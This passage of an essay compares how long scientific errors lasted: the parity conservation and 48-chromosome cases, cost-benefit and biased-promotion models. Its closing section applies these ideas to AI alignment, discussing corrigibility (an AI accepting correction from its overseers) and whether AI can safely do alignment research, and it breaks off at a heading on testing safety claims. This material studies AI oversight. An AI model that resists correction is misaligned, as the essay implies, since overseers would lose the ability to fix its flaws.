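Continental drift was hard to test, and most geologists were sure it was wrong, so either the difficulty or their certainty could explain why they took so long to accept it. Two errors from the 1920s help separate these causes. Physicists believed that the laws of physics are the same in mirror image, and geneticists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Hardly anyone questioned either belief, and for some years before 1956 a small team could have tested either one. When researchers did test them, specialists quickly changed their minds.

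### Left and right in physics

Bietenholz (2024) imagines a telephone call to an extraterrestrial in which the caller has trouble explaining what "left" means. Forman (1982), in *Parity*, points out that the listener could learn it only by doing an experiment that comes out differently for left and right. Physicists knew of no such experiment and assumed that none existed. If they were right, the mirror image of any physical process could also occur. They called this rule the conservation of parity and had applied it to every kind of interaction since 1925, according to NIST's *The Reversal of Parity Law in Nuclear Physics*.

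Physicists also used the rule to decide which theories to consider. In 1929 Hermann Weyl described a massless particle that would break the rule, and Wolfgang Pauli, a leading theorist, rejected the idea for that reason. In 1957 physicists revived Weyl's theory to describe the neutrino, a particle released in radioactive decay.

In the early 1950s, K mesons, short-lived particles that physicists made in accelerators, posed a problem for mirror symmetry. Some decayed into two lighter particles called pions, and others into three. Physicists give each state a parity of +1 or −1, depending on whether its mathematical description changes sign under reflection. The two-pion state had a parity of +1 and the three-pion state −1. If parity cannot change in a decay, the same particle cannot decay both ways, so there had to be two kinds of K meson. But the two kinds had the same mass and lifetime.

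Two young theorists, Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang, first tried to save the rule by supposing that such particles come in pairs with opposite parity. *The Weak Force* (2009) calls this solution rather desperate. In the spring of 1956, Lee and Yang checked how well existing experiments had tested the rule. Their paper, *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions* (1956), reported good evidence for it in electromagnetism and in the strong force, which holds nuclei together. For the weak force, which causes K mesons and many radioactive nuclei to decay, the paper called the rule "only an extrapolated hypothesis".

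This was surprising because physicists had studied beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron, for decades. But they had measured quantities that look the same in a mirror, such as the electrons' energies and the rate of decay. Suppose the weak force has a part of strength C that respects mirror symmetry and a part of strength C′ that does not. Lee and Yang showed that the usual measurements depend only on the squares of C and C′, so they cannot distinguish the two parts. A test of mirror symmetry has to measure a quantity that reverses under reflection, because only those quantities depend on the product CC′.

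One such quantity is the direction of the electron compared with the spin of the nucleus. The number of electrons that leave at an angle θ to the spin is proportional to

1 + α cos θ

where α depends on CC′ and is zero if parity holds. Imagine a nucleus that spins anticlockwise, seen from above, and sends most of its electrons downwards. In a mirror standing beside it, the nucleus spins clockwise but still sends most of its electrons down. A real nucleus that spins clockwise is the first one turned upside down, so it sends most of them up. The process in the mirror never happens in nature, and α is not zero.

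Accounts differ on how other physicists received the proposal. Time's *Death of a Law*, published in January 1957, says that laboratories offered their best facilities. According to *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu* (2025), physicists despised and even ridiculed the paper. *Wu Experiment* quotes Valentine Telegdi, who began a test in Chicago although his senior colleagues asked why he would waste time on "such an unlikely thing". Time's version seems too favorable, since it appeared just after the tests had succeeded and very few people had attempted one.

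### The cobalt and muon experiments

Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University was an expert on beta decay, and Lee had come to her office that spring to ask what experimenters knew. In her 1983 lecture *The Discovery of the Parity Violation in Weak Interactions* (Wu, 2008), she recalls that no experimenter had ever thought of testing the rule. She cancelled a trip abroad to test it, reasoning that the work would be worthwhile even if parity held, because it would set a limit on how badly the weak force could break the rule.

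Atomic nuclei normally point in all directions, which hides any tendency to emit electrons in one direction more than another. Wu planned to line up nuclei of radioactive cobalt-60 with a magnetic field, which works only within about a hundredth of a degree of absolute zero. Two or three American laboratories could do this. On 4 June 1956 she telephoned Ernest Ambler, whom she had never met, at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington, and he agreed at once to help.

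The cobalt had to lie in a layer about a twentieth of a millimetre thick, with an electron counter beside it inside the cold vessel. At first the layer warmed up and lost its alignment within seconds. Wu wanted to shield it with large crystals, but specialists told her that growing them took elaborate equipment, and she had neither the money nor the time. Working with a chemist and a student, she grew about ten in three weeks. The first shield fell apart when its glue failed in the cold, so the team tied the second together with nylon thread.

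In mid-December the team saw the imbalance they were looking for, with more electrons coming out against the direction of the nuclear spin than along it. The imbalance faded over about six minutes as the cobalt warmed and its nuclei lost their alignment, and it reversed when the team reversed the magnetic field. *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) also describes a control in which the team put cobalt that was too warm to align inside the same shield. The imbalance disappeared, so the magnetism of the crystals had not caused it. Wu roughly estimated that the effect was about as large as it could be.

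On Friday 4 January 1957, Lee and his colleagues discussed Wu's early results over lunch. Leon Lederman, who worked at Columbia's accelerator, recalls in *Cracks in the Mirror* that this was probably the first time anyone suggested the effect might be large. The accelerator produced pions. A pion decays into a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and the muon then decays into an electron. If both decays break mirror symmetry, the muons emerge with their spins already aligned, without any cooling, and more electrons then leave in some directions than in others.

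Lederman, Richard Garwin and a student, Marcel Weinrich, took over equipment that Weinrich was using for his thesis. The equipment stopped muons in a block of carbon and counted the electrons that came out. They wound a coil around the carbon so that a small current would turn the muons, then checked whether the count changed. Lederman told the Academy of Achievement that they began collecting data on Monday evening and had the answer by 3 a.m. on Tuesday. About twice as many electrons left in one direction as in the other.

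An effect this large can be detected with very little data. Distinguishing a two-to-one split from an even one with 80% power takes about 70 electrons, and the counters normally recorded about 20 a minute. If the split had been 51 to 49, the team would have needed about 20,000 electrons, and a slight flaw in the equipment could have produced the same imbalance. Lee and Yang had proposed the muon test in June 1956, but according to Time, physicists had thought it too difficult. Physicists' confidence in parity had probably made the test look harder than it was, because anyone who did expect a violation expected a tiny one.

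Wu's team finished its checks in the early hours of 9 January. Both groups' papers reached the *Physical Review* on 15 January, and Columbia held a press conference the same day. Pauli had just written that he did not believe God was "a weak left-hander". According to the American Physical Society, he wrote again two days later to ask how certain the news was. At the end of the month, a crowd filled the largest hall at the society's New York meeting to hear the results. Lee and Yang won the Nobel Prize that year. *The discovery of parity nonconservation* (2009) concludes that the cobalt and muon experiments, together with Telegdi's, settled the matter.

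### The electron-scattering results of 1928

Lee and Yang were wrong that nobody had done a relevant experiment. In 1928 R. T. Cox and colleagues at New York University bounced electrons from a radioactive source off targets twice, to see whether electrons can be polarised as light can. Cox's student C. T. Chase repeated the work with better equipment by 1930. *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A* (2018) reports that their results clearly show electrons from beta decay spinning mostly in the left-handed sense, which mirror symmetry forbids. But physicists recognised this only after 1957. Lee and Yang probably missed the papers because Cox had presented the work as the electron version of an optical experiment and had not connected it to parity.

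It seems too harsh to count the 1928 result as the first serious evidence against parity, which would make the correction lag 29 years. Nobody in 1928 had a theory of the weak force, so an odd scattering result could have meant many things, including faulty equipment. Still, the experiment shows that a university laboratory could have detected the effect decades before anyone looked for it on purpose.

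The 1957 tests required little new work because other research had already produced most of what they needed. Ambler and others had aligned cobalt-60 nuclei by 1953 for other studies. Columbia's accelerator was already making muons, and Weinrich's counters had measured muon lifetimes in many elements. Wu's experiment took five physicists and a few helpers about seven months, and the muon experiment took three people a long weekend.

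### Counting human chromosomes

Chromosomes, the bundles of DNA in a cell's nucleus, are tiny and colourless, and for most of a cell's life they are long, tangled threads. Researchers can count them only while the cell is dividing, when they become short and thick, and even then they overlap. Few adult cells divide often, apart from those that produce sperm, and researchers need fresh samples of these. Estimates before the 1920s ran from 8 to 64, according to Distillations' *Joe Hin Tjio Counts Chromosomes* (2024).

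In 1912 the Belgian Hans de Winiwarter counted 47 chromosomes in men and 48 in women. Theophilus Painter, a zoologist at the University of Texas, then studied tissue from three men whom a doctor had castrated at an asylum, and decided on 48 for both sexes. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* reports that he chose 48 even though he noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. Over the next 33 years, at least 40 studies confirmed 48.

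Painter worked from thin slices of tissue, and slicing can cut a chromosome in two or leave out part of a cell. He tried to avoid bias by finishing each drawing before he counted. But when one drawing showed 50 chromosomes, he explained that the cell lay across two slices and that some of its chromosomes had probably been cut. Martin and Lynch (2009), in *Counting Things and People*, argue that routine judgements like this can bias a count towards the expected number. Painter's explanation was reasonable, but he would have had less reason to look for one if he had counted the expected 48.

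By the 1950s researchers had much better methods. They grew human cells in the laboratory, which gave them many dividing cells, and squashed whole cells flat instead of slicing them. The chemical colchicine stopped the cells in the middle of dividing. T. C. Hsu in Texas found by accident that a very dilute salt solution makes cells swell and spreads their chromosomes apart.

Better methods did not immediately correct the count. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that in 1952 Hsu published counts from 124 spleen cells. He found 48 chromosomes in 91 of them and 46 in only 11. Leo Sachs also reported 48 that year and wrote, "Application of the correct technique has given the correct chromosome number".

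Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working at Lund in Sweden, combined these methods on lung cells from four embryos. They used colchicine, limited the salt treatment to a minute or two to keep the outlines sharp, and pressed the cells very gently. *The Chromosome Number of Man* (Tjio and Levan, 1956) reports 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 cells. The result surprised Tjio and Levan, who declined to state that 46 was the human number until someone had checked the cells that produce sperm. Other specialists were less cautious, and according to Martin and Lynch the field agreed on 46 "almost overnight".

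Who first counted 46 human chromosomes is disputed. Tjio said he did it alone, at two in the morning during the Christmas break. In *50 years after*, Arnason (2006) concluded from the laboratory's logbook that Levan made the first rough counts just before Christmas and Tjio made the first conclusive preparations in early January.

### Expectation or poor preparations

One group apparently found the correct number before Tjio and Levan but did not trust it. Tjio and Levan write that earlier in 1955, Eva Hansen-Melander and two colleagues in Sweden repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in embryonic liver cells but suspended the work because they could not find all 48. Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes* says instead that she and her husband were convinced 48 was wrong but for some reason did not publish. Tjio and Levan's version is probably closer to the truth, since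 they wrote it within months and had spoken to her. Levan himself had once found a cell with 48 chromosomes in a laboratory culture and assumed it was normal.

Tjio and Levan thought that one of Hsu's published pictures fitted 46 chromosomes better than 48, as did many earlier pictures. *Distillations* concludes that Painter's authority had kept everyone else from seeing this.

Poor preparations probably contributed to the error as well. Tjio and Levan called earlier counts "extremely difficult" and thought exact counts were hard even with Hsu's method. It is also much easier to see 46 chromosomes in a blurred photograph after being told there are 46. Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, suggests a physical cause for the miscount, since one pair of chromosomes has a narrow waist that makes it look like two pairs joined end to end. If so, different people could have made the same mistake independently.

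Poor preparations alone would produce scattered counts, too low when chromosomes overlapped and too high when they broke, so they don't easily explain why so many people arrived at exactly 48. Either the narrow waist misled them all or they knew what number to expect. The liver study supports the second explanation, because its researchers saw 46 and thought their material was faulty. Most likely, bad preparations produced the error in the 1920s and made it hard to refute, and expectation kept it going for at least the last few years, when the methods were good enough to correct it.

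Tjio and Levan made judgement calls too. They left out low counts from cells that looked damaged, and suggested that the few doubtful counts of 47 and 48 came from chromosomes pressed in from elsewhere. Their result deserves more trust because it went against their expectation and because their pictures were clear. Any reader could count the chromosomes in the famous photograph. UCLA's *Chromosome Photography and the Human Karyotype* (2015) notes that this photograph at first served to prove the quality of the preparations.

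There had also been little reason to check. Martin and Lynch point out that 48 was good enough for catalogues of species. But in the 1950s, doctors began to suspect that some diseases came from abnormal chromosomes, so they needed to know what a normal set looked like.

### Separating cost from consensus

| | Mirror symmetry | Chromosome number |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists accepted the error from | about 1925 | early 1920s |
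| The main methods of the decisive test existed by | about 1953 | about 1952 |
| Someone ran the test | December 1956 to January 1957 | December 1955 to January 1956 |
| Most specialists accepted the result | within weeks | almost at once |

Both errors lasted about thirty years, but for most of that time nobody had the methods that eventually exposed them. Once the methods were available, three or four years passed before anyone used them for this purpose. Those years are the part of the delay most clearly due to consensus. Consensus could account for much more of the delay if someone who took the question seriously could have found the error using Cox's scattering experiment or Painter's best cells.

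Consensus delayed correction in both cases without suppressing evidence. Physicists saw no need to test parity, and the Swedish liver group apparently took its own chromosome counts as a sign of failure. As with ulcers, the correction lag does not include this kind of delay, so both fields look almost perfect by that measure.

Strong agreement did little to slow acceptance once the results were clear. Some physicists were as sure of parity as American surgeons were of radical mastectomy, and they gave it up within a month. Surgeons also waited much longer for a test, since they could have run a trial twenty years before they did. One reason may be that consensus can block a test much more easily when the test depends on the people who share it. Bernard Fisher needed a network of hospitals full of surgeons willing to assign operations at random. Wu needed four collaborators and some borrowed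 equipment, so it hardly mattered that most physicists thought the idea absurd.

Two cases cannot establish this as a rule, especially two chosen because they ended so quickly. They show that a strong consensus can collapse in weeks, but not how often it does. The cases also had advantages besides a clear test. The effects were huge, other laboratories could repeat the work cheaply, and no patient's treatment or company's sales depended on the old answer. Giving up parity also solved the puzzle of the K mesons for physicists, much as the magnetic profiles of 1966 solved problems for geologists. Any of these advantages could have mattered as much as the clarity of the result, and because the two cases share nearly all of them, comparing the cases cannot show which did.

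## How test cost and consensus together set the speed of correction

The table compares mirror symmetry and the chromosome count with the five earlier cases. Its dates are approximate, and the year a test became possible is often a matter of judgement.

| Error | How long it lasted | Main cost of the test | Test possible | Test run | From result to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical mastectomy saves more lives (United States) | About 85 years, to 1979 | Willing surgeons and patients, years of follow-up | 1951 at the latest | 1971 to 1974 (first results) | About 5 years |
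| Suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives | About 10 years or more, to 1989 | Thousands of patients, doctors willing to give a placebo | About 1980 | 1987 to 1989 | About a year for the two drugs tested, longer for older ones |
| Beta-blockers help patients whose hearts pump normally | Unclear, because the belief became false gradually | Money, thousands of patients, years of follow-up | About 2000, cheaply by 2013 | 2017 to 2025 | Unfinished in 2026 |
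| Acid is the main cause of ulcers | Most of the twentieth century, to about 1994 | A drug combination that worked, a year or more of follow-up | 1960s at the latest | 1985 to 1993 | 4 to 6 years after the first trial reported |
| Continents stay in place | About 55 years after Wegener's proposal | Ships, instruments, dated lava | Early to mid-1960s | 1965 to 1966 | A few years for sea-floor specialists, about 10 for most geologists |
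| The laws of physics are the same in mirror image | About 32 years, to 1957 | Extreme cold or an accelerator | About 1953 | December 1956 to January 1957 | Weeks |
| Human cells have 48 chromosomes | About 33 years, to 1956 | Clear preparations of dividing cells | About 1952 | December 1955 to January 1956 | Almost at once |

In all six finished cases, most of the delay came before the decisive result, which gives little support to the idea that whole professions ignore proof for decades. But the table can include only errors that specialists eventually gave up. It leaves out errors that nobody has yet tested properly and any that specialists still hold despite a good test, so it probably makes correction look faster and more certain than it is.

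The cases differ mainly in why the test came so late. For most of the time that people accepted the errors about continents, mirror symmetry and chromosomes, nobody had the methods that eventually exposed them. Surgeons, by contrast, could have run their trial twenty years earlier, and doctors could have tried antibiotics on ulcers at least twenty years before they did.

The speed of correction depended little on the cost of the test alone, and more on how that cost compared with how much somebody wanted the answer. The ulcer trial that Lykoudis proposed in 1967 needed about 100 patients and some pills, and nobody ran it. The sea-floor surveys needed ocean-going ships, but they went ahead because the US Navy wanted the data for its own reasons.

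### When a test is worth its cost

A simple decision model makes this more precise. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of how anyone in these cases reasoned. Suppose a perfect test costs C, and correcting the error, if there is one, would be worth B. The people who decide whether to run the test think there is a probability p that the accepted belief is wrong. The test is worth running when

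p × B > C

Suppose a test costs $20 million and would bring a benefit of $100 million if the established view is wrong. If the people deciding whether to run it put the chance of error at 2%, the expected benefit is $2 million, a tenth of the cost. If they put it at 30%, the expected benefit is $30 million and they should run the test. The break-even point is a 20% chance of error.

The effects of cost and consensus therefore multiply. A field with 2% doubt is a factor of ten short of justifying the test. It can close that gap if the test becomes ten times cheaper, if specialists become ten times more doubtful, or if the price halves while doubt rises fivefold. The more doubt there is, the less the cost has to fall, and where there is almost none, even a large fall may change nothing.

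The Swedish trial of clot removal shows how a lower cost reduces the doubt needed to justify a test. The trial cost about $300,000, so for a benefit of $100 million, a doubt of just 0.3% would have justified running it. At the $41,000 a patient that drug makers typically spend, a trial with the same 7,244 patients would have cost nearly $300 million, which no amount of doubt would have justified for the same benefit.

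Consensus also raises C by making volunteers for a trial harder to find. It can lower B too, because a correction is worth little if nobody acts on it, so a profession known for ignoring results can discourage people from producing them. Suppose a funder with 30% doubt expects only half the profession to heed the result. The expected benefit falls from $30 million to $15 million, which is less than the test costs.

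The speed of correction also depends on how many doubters a test needs. Wu needed only a few willing colleagues, while Fisher needed doubters in many hospitals. A test that needs one doubter would come sooner than one that needs a hundred, even if physicists were on average as confident as surgeons.

Real tests are imperfect. A test with 80% power detects an existing error, and so delivers its benefit, only 80% of the time, which raises the break-even doubt from 20% to 25%. A test with very low power is worth running only if it costs almost nothing. The two good longitude measurements in Greenland were nearly worthless for detecting the real speed of drift, because their power was hardly higher than their 5% false-alarm rate. A fuller model would also subtract the harm from false alarms, which make people abandon true beliefs.

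Leaving an error uncorrected can be the right decision. Suppose a field holds 100 beliefs like the one above and two of them are wrong. Testing them all would cost $2 billion and bring in $200 million. Nobody could know in advance which two to test, so the field would be better off leaving both errors in place.

That argument depends on the 2% being accurate. Agreement among colleagues deserves some trust. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) mentions an argument that conforming to others tends to improve beliefs in some situations, because it is a rough way of pooling independent data. But the data have to be independent, and a geneticist who treated the 40 or more studies that found 48 chromosomes as independent evidence would have been far too confident. In the two large counts of medical reversals, 24% and 40% of the tested practices failed. The way researchers chose those practices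 may have raised the figures, but they still give reason to doubt the 2%.

A field can also get stuck under the decision model. If doubt is too low to justify a test, nobody runs one, no new evidence appears, and doubt stays low. Explaining how a field might escape, or fail to, requires a model in which opinion changes over time.

### A model of biased promotion

Akerlof and Michaillat built a model to examine the economist Milton Friedman's claim that a shortage of experiments slows the removal of false theories in the social sciences but does not prevent it. In the model, a field is split between two theories, one of which is closer to the truth, though nobody knows which.

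At time t, B(t) senior scientists hold the better theory and W(t) hold the worse one. The share who hold the better theory is

σ = B ÷ (B + W)

Each senior scientist trains students at a rate λ and retires at a rate δ. Students adopt their adviser's theory and keep it for life. When a student applies for a permanent post, a randomly chosen senior scientist decides on the application.

Two probabilities describe how well the field judges applicants when there is no bias. The first, α, is the chance of rejecting someone who holds the better theory, which Akerlof and Michaillat call significance. The second, 1 − β, is the chance of rejecting someone who holds the worse theory, which they call power. Power in this sense depends on both the quality of the field's evidence and whether senior scientists use it when they choose their successors.

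Bias, written ε, makes evaluators kinder to applicants who agree with them. Someone who holds the better theory faces a rejection rate of (1 − ε)α from an evaluator on the same side and (1 + ε)α from one on the other side. Someone who holds the worse theory gets the post with probability (1 + ε)β from a like-minded evaluator and (1 − ε)β from an opponent. With a significance of 0.4, a power of 0.5 and a bias of 0.2, applicants have these chances:

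| Applicant holds | No bias | Evaluator holds better theory | Evaluator holds worse theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better theory | 60% | 68% | 52% |
| Worse theory | 50% | 40% | 60% |

When evaluators are unbiased, applicants with the better theory do better. But an evaluator who holds the worse theory prefers applicants who share it, 60% to 52%. If most evaluators hold the worse theory, it gains supporters faster than the better one.

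To find out which side gains, compare growth rates. The group with the better theory grows at λ times its applicants' average chance of a post, minus δ. The other group grows at λ times its own applicants' average chance, minus δ. Retirement affects both equally and drops out, which leaves

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ)

where J is the difference between the two average chances:

J(σ) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ

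With the numbers above, J is −0.08 + 0.36σ. If 10% of senior scientists hold the better theory, J is −0.044. Its applicants get posts 53.6% of the time and their rivals 58%, so the better theory loses ground. That leaves fewer sympathetic evaluators for the next round, and it loses ground faster relative to its size. J is zero at the threshold

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) ÷ (ε(α + β))]

which here is 0.22. If fewer than 22% of senior scientists hold the better theory at the start, it dies out. If more than 22% do, it takes over.

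The threshold disappears when power is high enough. If power is at least

α + ε ÷ (1 + ε)

then J is never negative, and the better theory wins from any starting share above zero. With these numbers the critical power is 0.567, not much above the 0.5 at which the theory could die out. A field that already has some supporters of the better theory needs slightly less. If their share is 10%, a power of 0.538 is enough to turn the decline around. Less bias also works. With a bias of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the critical power falls to 0.491, so a field with a power of 0.5 would find the truth eventually.

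Friedman's claim holds if nobody is biased. J is then power minus significance, 0.1 in this example, whatever the share of supporters. If each senior scientist puts forward one applicant every five years, the better theory takes about 220 years to rise from 10% to 90% of the field. With a power of 0.9, it would take 44 years. Without bias, then, low power slows correction but does not prevent it. With a bias of 0.2 and a power of 0.5, however, the better theory would disappear if it started at 10%.

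The idea came from experiments on flour beetles in Chicago, which Akerlof and Michaillat (2017) describe in *Beetles*, an earlier version of the paper. When two species shared a jar, one always died out, but it was not always the less fit one. Beetles of each species ate both species' eggs but preferred the other's, so whichever species got ahead tended to stay ahead.

### Whether history supports the model

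Akerlof and Michaillat offer two historical examples besides radical mastectomy and Copernicus's astronomy. One is Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer who argued in 1887 that an economy can have more productive capacity than people are willing and able to pay for. Leading economists dismissed or ignored him until the Great Depression, which in effect tested the old view in a way no economist could have arranged.

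Their other example is bloodletting. In the 1830s the Paris doctor Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of the illness with similar patients bled later. The death rate was 76% higher in the early group. Michaillat, in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, calls this an early randomised trial, but the 2018 paper describes matched groups, not random assignment. The comparison was unfair to early bleeding, because a patient who died on the third day could only belong to the early group. Later figures from Edinburgh were harder to dismiss. John Hughes Bennett treated 105 pneumonia patients without bleeding and lost none, whereas more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. Yet the 1942 edition of a leading textbook still recommended local bleeding for some patients.

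In this model, power depends on more than the quality of the evidence, as bloodletting shows. Nineteenth-century doctors had useful figures but judged a young colleague by how well he carried out existing treatments. Many thought that treating their patients according to somebody else's statistics was a failure of duty. The same was true of surgeons who trained by learning to do radical mastectomies. Michaillat credits the success of the natural sciences both to powerful tests and to promoting people whose work respects the results. He doubts that anthropologists, who study small populations, or economists, who can't experiment on whole countries, will ever have tests as powerful.

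The most questionable assumption is that scientists never change their minds. Two surveys allow a rough check. The share of New Jersey surgeons who preferred radical mastectomy fell from 83% in 1971 to 37% in 1977. If careers last thirty years, a fifth of surgeons retire in six years. Even if all their successors had rejected the operation, about 66% of surgeons would still have preferred it in 1977 if nobody had changed their mind. A similar calculation for American geologists gives about 36% still not accepting continental drift by 1977, but the real figure was about 13%. Both calculations assume that the number of specialists stayed constant, and opinion in a fast-growing field could change faster. Still, the surveys strongly suggest that many surgeons and geologists changed their minds in mid-career, as physicists certainly did in January 1957.

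In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a few scientists must switch to a new theory at the beginning to become its first supporters, but nobody can switch after that. It would be strange if evidence could persuade scientists only while it was still weak. If even a small fraction of senior scientists switched to the better theory each year, and none switched back, the theory could not die out completely. If enough of them switched, the theory could pass the threshold.

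Other simplifications matter less. The main result still holds when a committee makes the decision, when supporters of the better theory are more biased, and when they train more students. In the earlier version, the bias of the new theory's supporters doesn't affect whether the old theory can win at all, because a new theory has almost no senior supporters who could favour anyone.

A more serious problem is that power is fixed in the model. In practice it depends on which tests people run, and by the decision model above, they run fewer when nearly everyone agrees. So power should be lowest when the better theory has few supporters, which makes the trap harder to escape than the equations imply. But people outside the field can raise power without persuading anyone inside it, as geologists did for students of the sea floor by dating reversals from lava on land.

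### What happens when a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) cites three studies that tested whether established scientists are slower than newcomers to accept a revolutionary idea, and reports that the evidence for this is weak. These studies give little support to the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If Planck was right, the no-conversion assumption would be a fair approximation.

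"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" compares publications in small life-science subfields where a star researcher had died with publications in similar subfields whose stars were still alive. From a group of 12,935 elite life scientists, it identifies 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active.

After a star died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%. The number by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and within five years this rise made up for the fall. Among the papers by everyone else, the number that ended up in the most-cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not increase. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they mostly did not build on the star's papers.

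Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a government funding panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal, so few were in a position to block rivals. Outsiders apparently stayed away because they did not want to challenge someone so eminent. The increase was largest in the fields of the most accomplished stars. It tended to be smaller where a star's collaborators sat on funding panels or received much of the money, although some of these differences could be due to chance.

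This is good evidence that one person's standing can affect which questions other people take up. As with mirror symmetry, work can go undone without anyone suppressing it. The finding is much weaker evidence about established errors, because Azoulay and colleagues did not find that the newcomers overturned what a field believed, and a measure of how disruptive their new papers were suggested they had not. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The results may not carry over to fields such as particle physics, where who can work on what depends on access to large machines.

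### Whether scientists can share too much

The scientists in Akerlof and Michaillat's model fail because they are biased and stubborn, but scientists without these faults can also settle on the wrong answer, as they do in a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), Zollman found that in some situations a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, although it takes longer to reach the right answer.

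Imagine doctors with an old drug that works for exactly half of patients and a new one that works for either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with some degree of belief that the new drug is better. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug he or she thinks is better, then looks at the results, along with those of any colleagues he or she is in touch with. If s of n patients recover on the new drug, the odds that it is the better one are multiplied by

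(0.501 ÷ 0.499)^(2s − n)

Suppose the new drug really is better, and a doctor is 52% sure of it. On average, 501 of 1,000 patients given the drug will recover, but ordinary bad luck could lower that to 485. That result would cut the doctor's confidence to 49%, enough to prompt a return to the old drug. Treating patients with the old drug provides no evidence about the new one, so the doctor can then learn more only from colleagues who still use the new drug. If all the doctors see each other's results, one unlucky round can make them all switch at once, and then nobody will ever discover the mistake. If each doctor sees the results of only two others, someone is more likely to keep using the new drug and eventually persuade the rest.

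*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of numbers, at least 10,000 times for each setting. In some groups everyone shared results with everyone else, while in others, arranged in a ring, each member heard from two neighbours. Sharing less helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that the two drugs were nearly equal, the group was small, or each round produced little data.

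With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new drug worked for 51% of patients, and it disappeared by 52.5%. The advantage shrank because misleading results become rarer as the drug's success rate rises. If the drug works for 50.1% of patients, fewer than half of a doctor's 1,000 patients recover in almost half of all rounds. At 52.5%, this happens in about one round in twenty.

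Large groups hardly benefit from the ring either. Even when the drugs were only a tenth of a percentage point apart, 100 doctors who shared everything chose the better drug 99.12% of the time, against 100% for the ring. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 when everyone shared, and few patients would accept that delay for such a small gain in accuracy.

Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to restrict information when good data are scarce. A field can protect itself better if some people keep testing the less popular option, or if everyone demands more data before giving up on it. In other versions of the model, groups that share everything do better than the ring when scientists regularly try the option they think is worse. Sharing also helps when some members are biased and only want to win the others over. In all these models, opinion should stay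 divided for a while, but restricting information is a wasteful way to keep it divided.

Zollman's historical example was the ulcer bacteria, but later research has undermined it. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement will be easy to find. It would have to be a case where a whole field first worked on the better theory and then dropped it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely. They argue that fields seldom drop such a theory outright; usually some people hold on to it and a controversy follows. A result that reaches everyone also reaches the people most likely to notice what is wrong with it. They mention continental drift and Mendel's work on heredity as ideas that scientists wrongly rejected or ignored, but not because misleading results had spread. The model may still describe something real, but at present it shows only that sharing results could do harm.

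### Which model fits which case

The decision model fits the beta-blocker trials best. Swedish researchers had shown how to run a large trial cheaply, but the large beta-blocker trials began only some years later, when doubt had spread. The model also fits mirror symmetry and the chromosome count, where the tests had become fairly cheap but hardly anyone thought the accepted answer might be wrong.

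The biased promotion model fits American breast surgery up to 1971. A surgeon who preferred the smaller operation could lose the right to operate, and evidence against the larger one had little effect on who became a senior surgeon. The model fits the years after that less well, because surgeons changed their minds too fast for retirements to explain the shift. Continental drift follows the pattern of a sudden rise in power followed by a revolution, but there too the revolution came largely because scientists changed their minds.

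None of the seven cases is a clear example of too much sharing. Survival rates after large and small breast operations were close enough to make this the hard kind of problem, but surgeons who favoured Halsted's operation were not simply following unlucky data. In several cases the harm came from too little sharing. The lorcainide result went unpublished for more than a decade, Cox's scattering results never reached the theorists who needed them, and the Navy kept its depth charts secret. The chromosome count comes closest to Zollman's worry, since knowing what others had found seems to have biased people's own counts. But his model assumes that everyone reads the data correctly, and the geneticists apparently misread theirs.

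The case of drugs for irregular heartbeat needs a different explanation, because cardiologists had plenty of data but the data were misleading. Akerlof and Michaillat briefly note that if a field's way of judging work favours the worse theory, so that a test's power is lower than its significance level, the worse theory wins even if nobody is biased. Researchers counted a drug as a success only if it suppressed extra beats, which is why Hampton's group lost interest in beta-blockers.

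## Alignment claims that are costly to test

Cardiologists trusted a misleading proxy measure until a trial counted deaths. Alignment researchers also depend on proxies, but some hope that the AI systems they build will help find the mistakes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the best-known argument for this hope in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it and helps them find what needs correcting. Christiano argued that a system that is only roughly corrigible at first would help fix its remaining flaws.

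He reasoned that an AI system would normally design a successor that shares its goals. If those goals are a slightly distorted version of what people want, the successor inherits the distortion. A corrigible system would instead try to give its successor the goals people want it to have. It might know those goals only approximately, but it would know that people want the approximation to improve. The errors should therefore shrink from one generation to the next, as long as the first system is close enough.

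Nobody knows how close to corrigible a system must be for the argument to hold. The argument is also mainly about willingness to accept correction, and willing people still miss mistakes. John Hampton's group tried to publish its lorcainide result, but attributed the nine deaths on the drug, against one on placebo, to chance. A corrigible AI system could also misread an experiment in good faith. Corrigibility would remove much of the resistance to correction, but it would not make decisive tests easier to run.

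The hope matters because some researchers want AI systems to do most alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes a milestone at which AI systems safely do every part of this research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that reaching this milestone is no harder than building an aligned *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than people, and that it would make the remaining work go much faster.

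### Four claims ranked by test cost

Someone who calls an AI system safe could be making any of several claims, and some are far cheaper to test than others.

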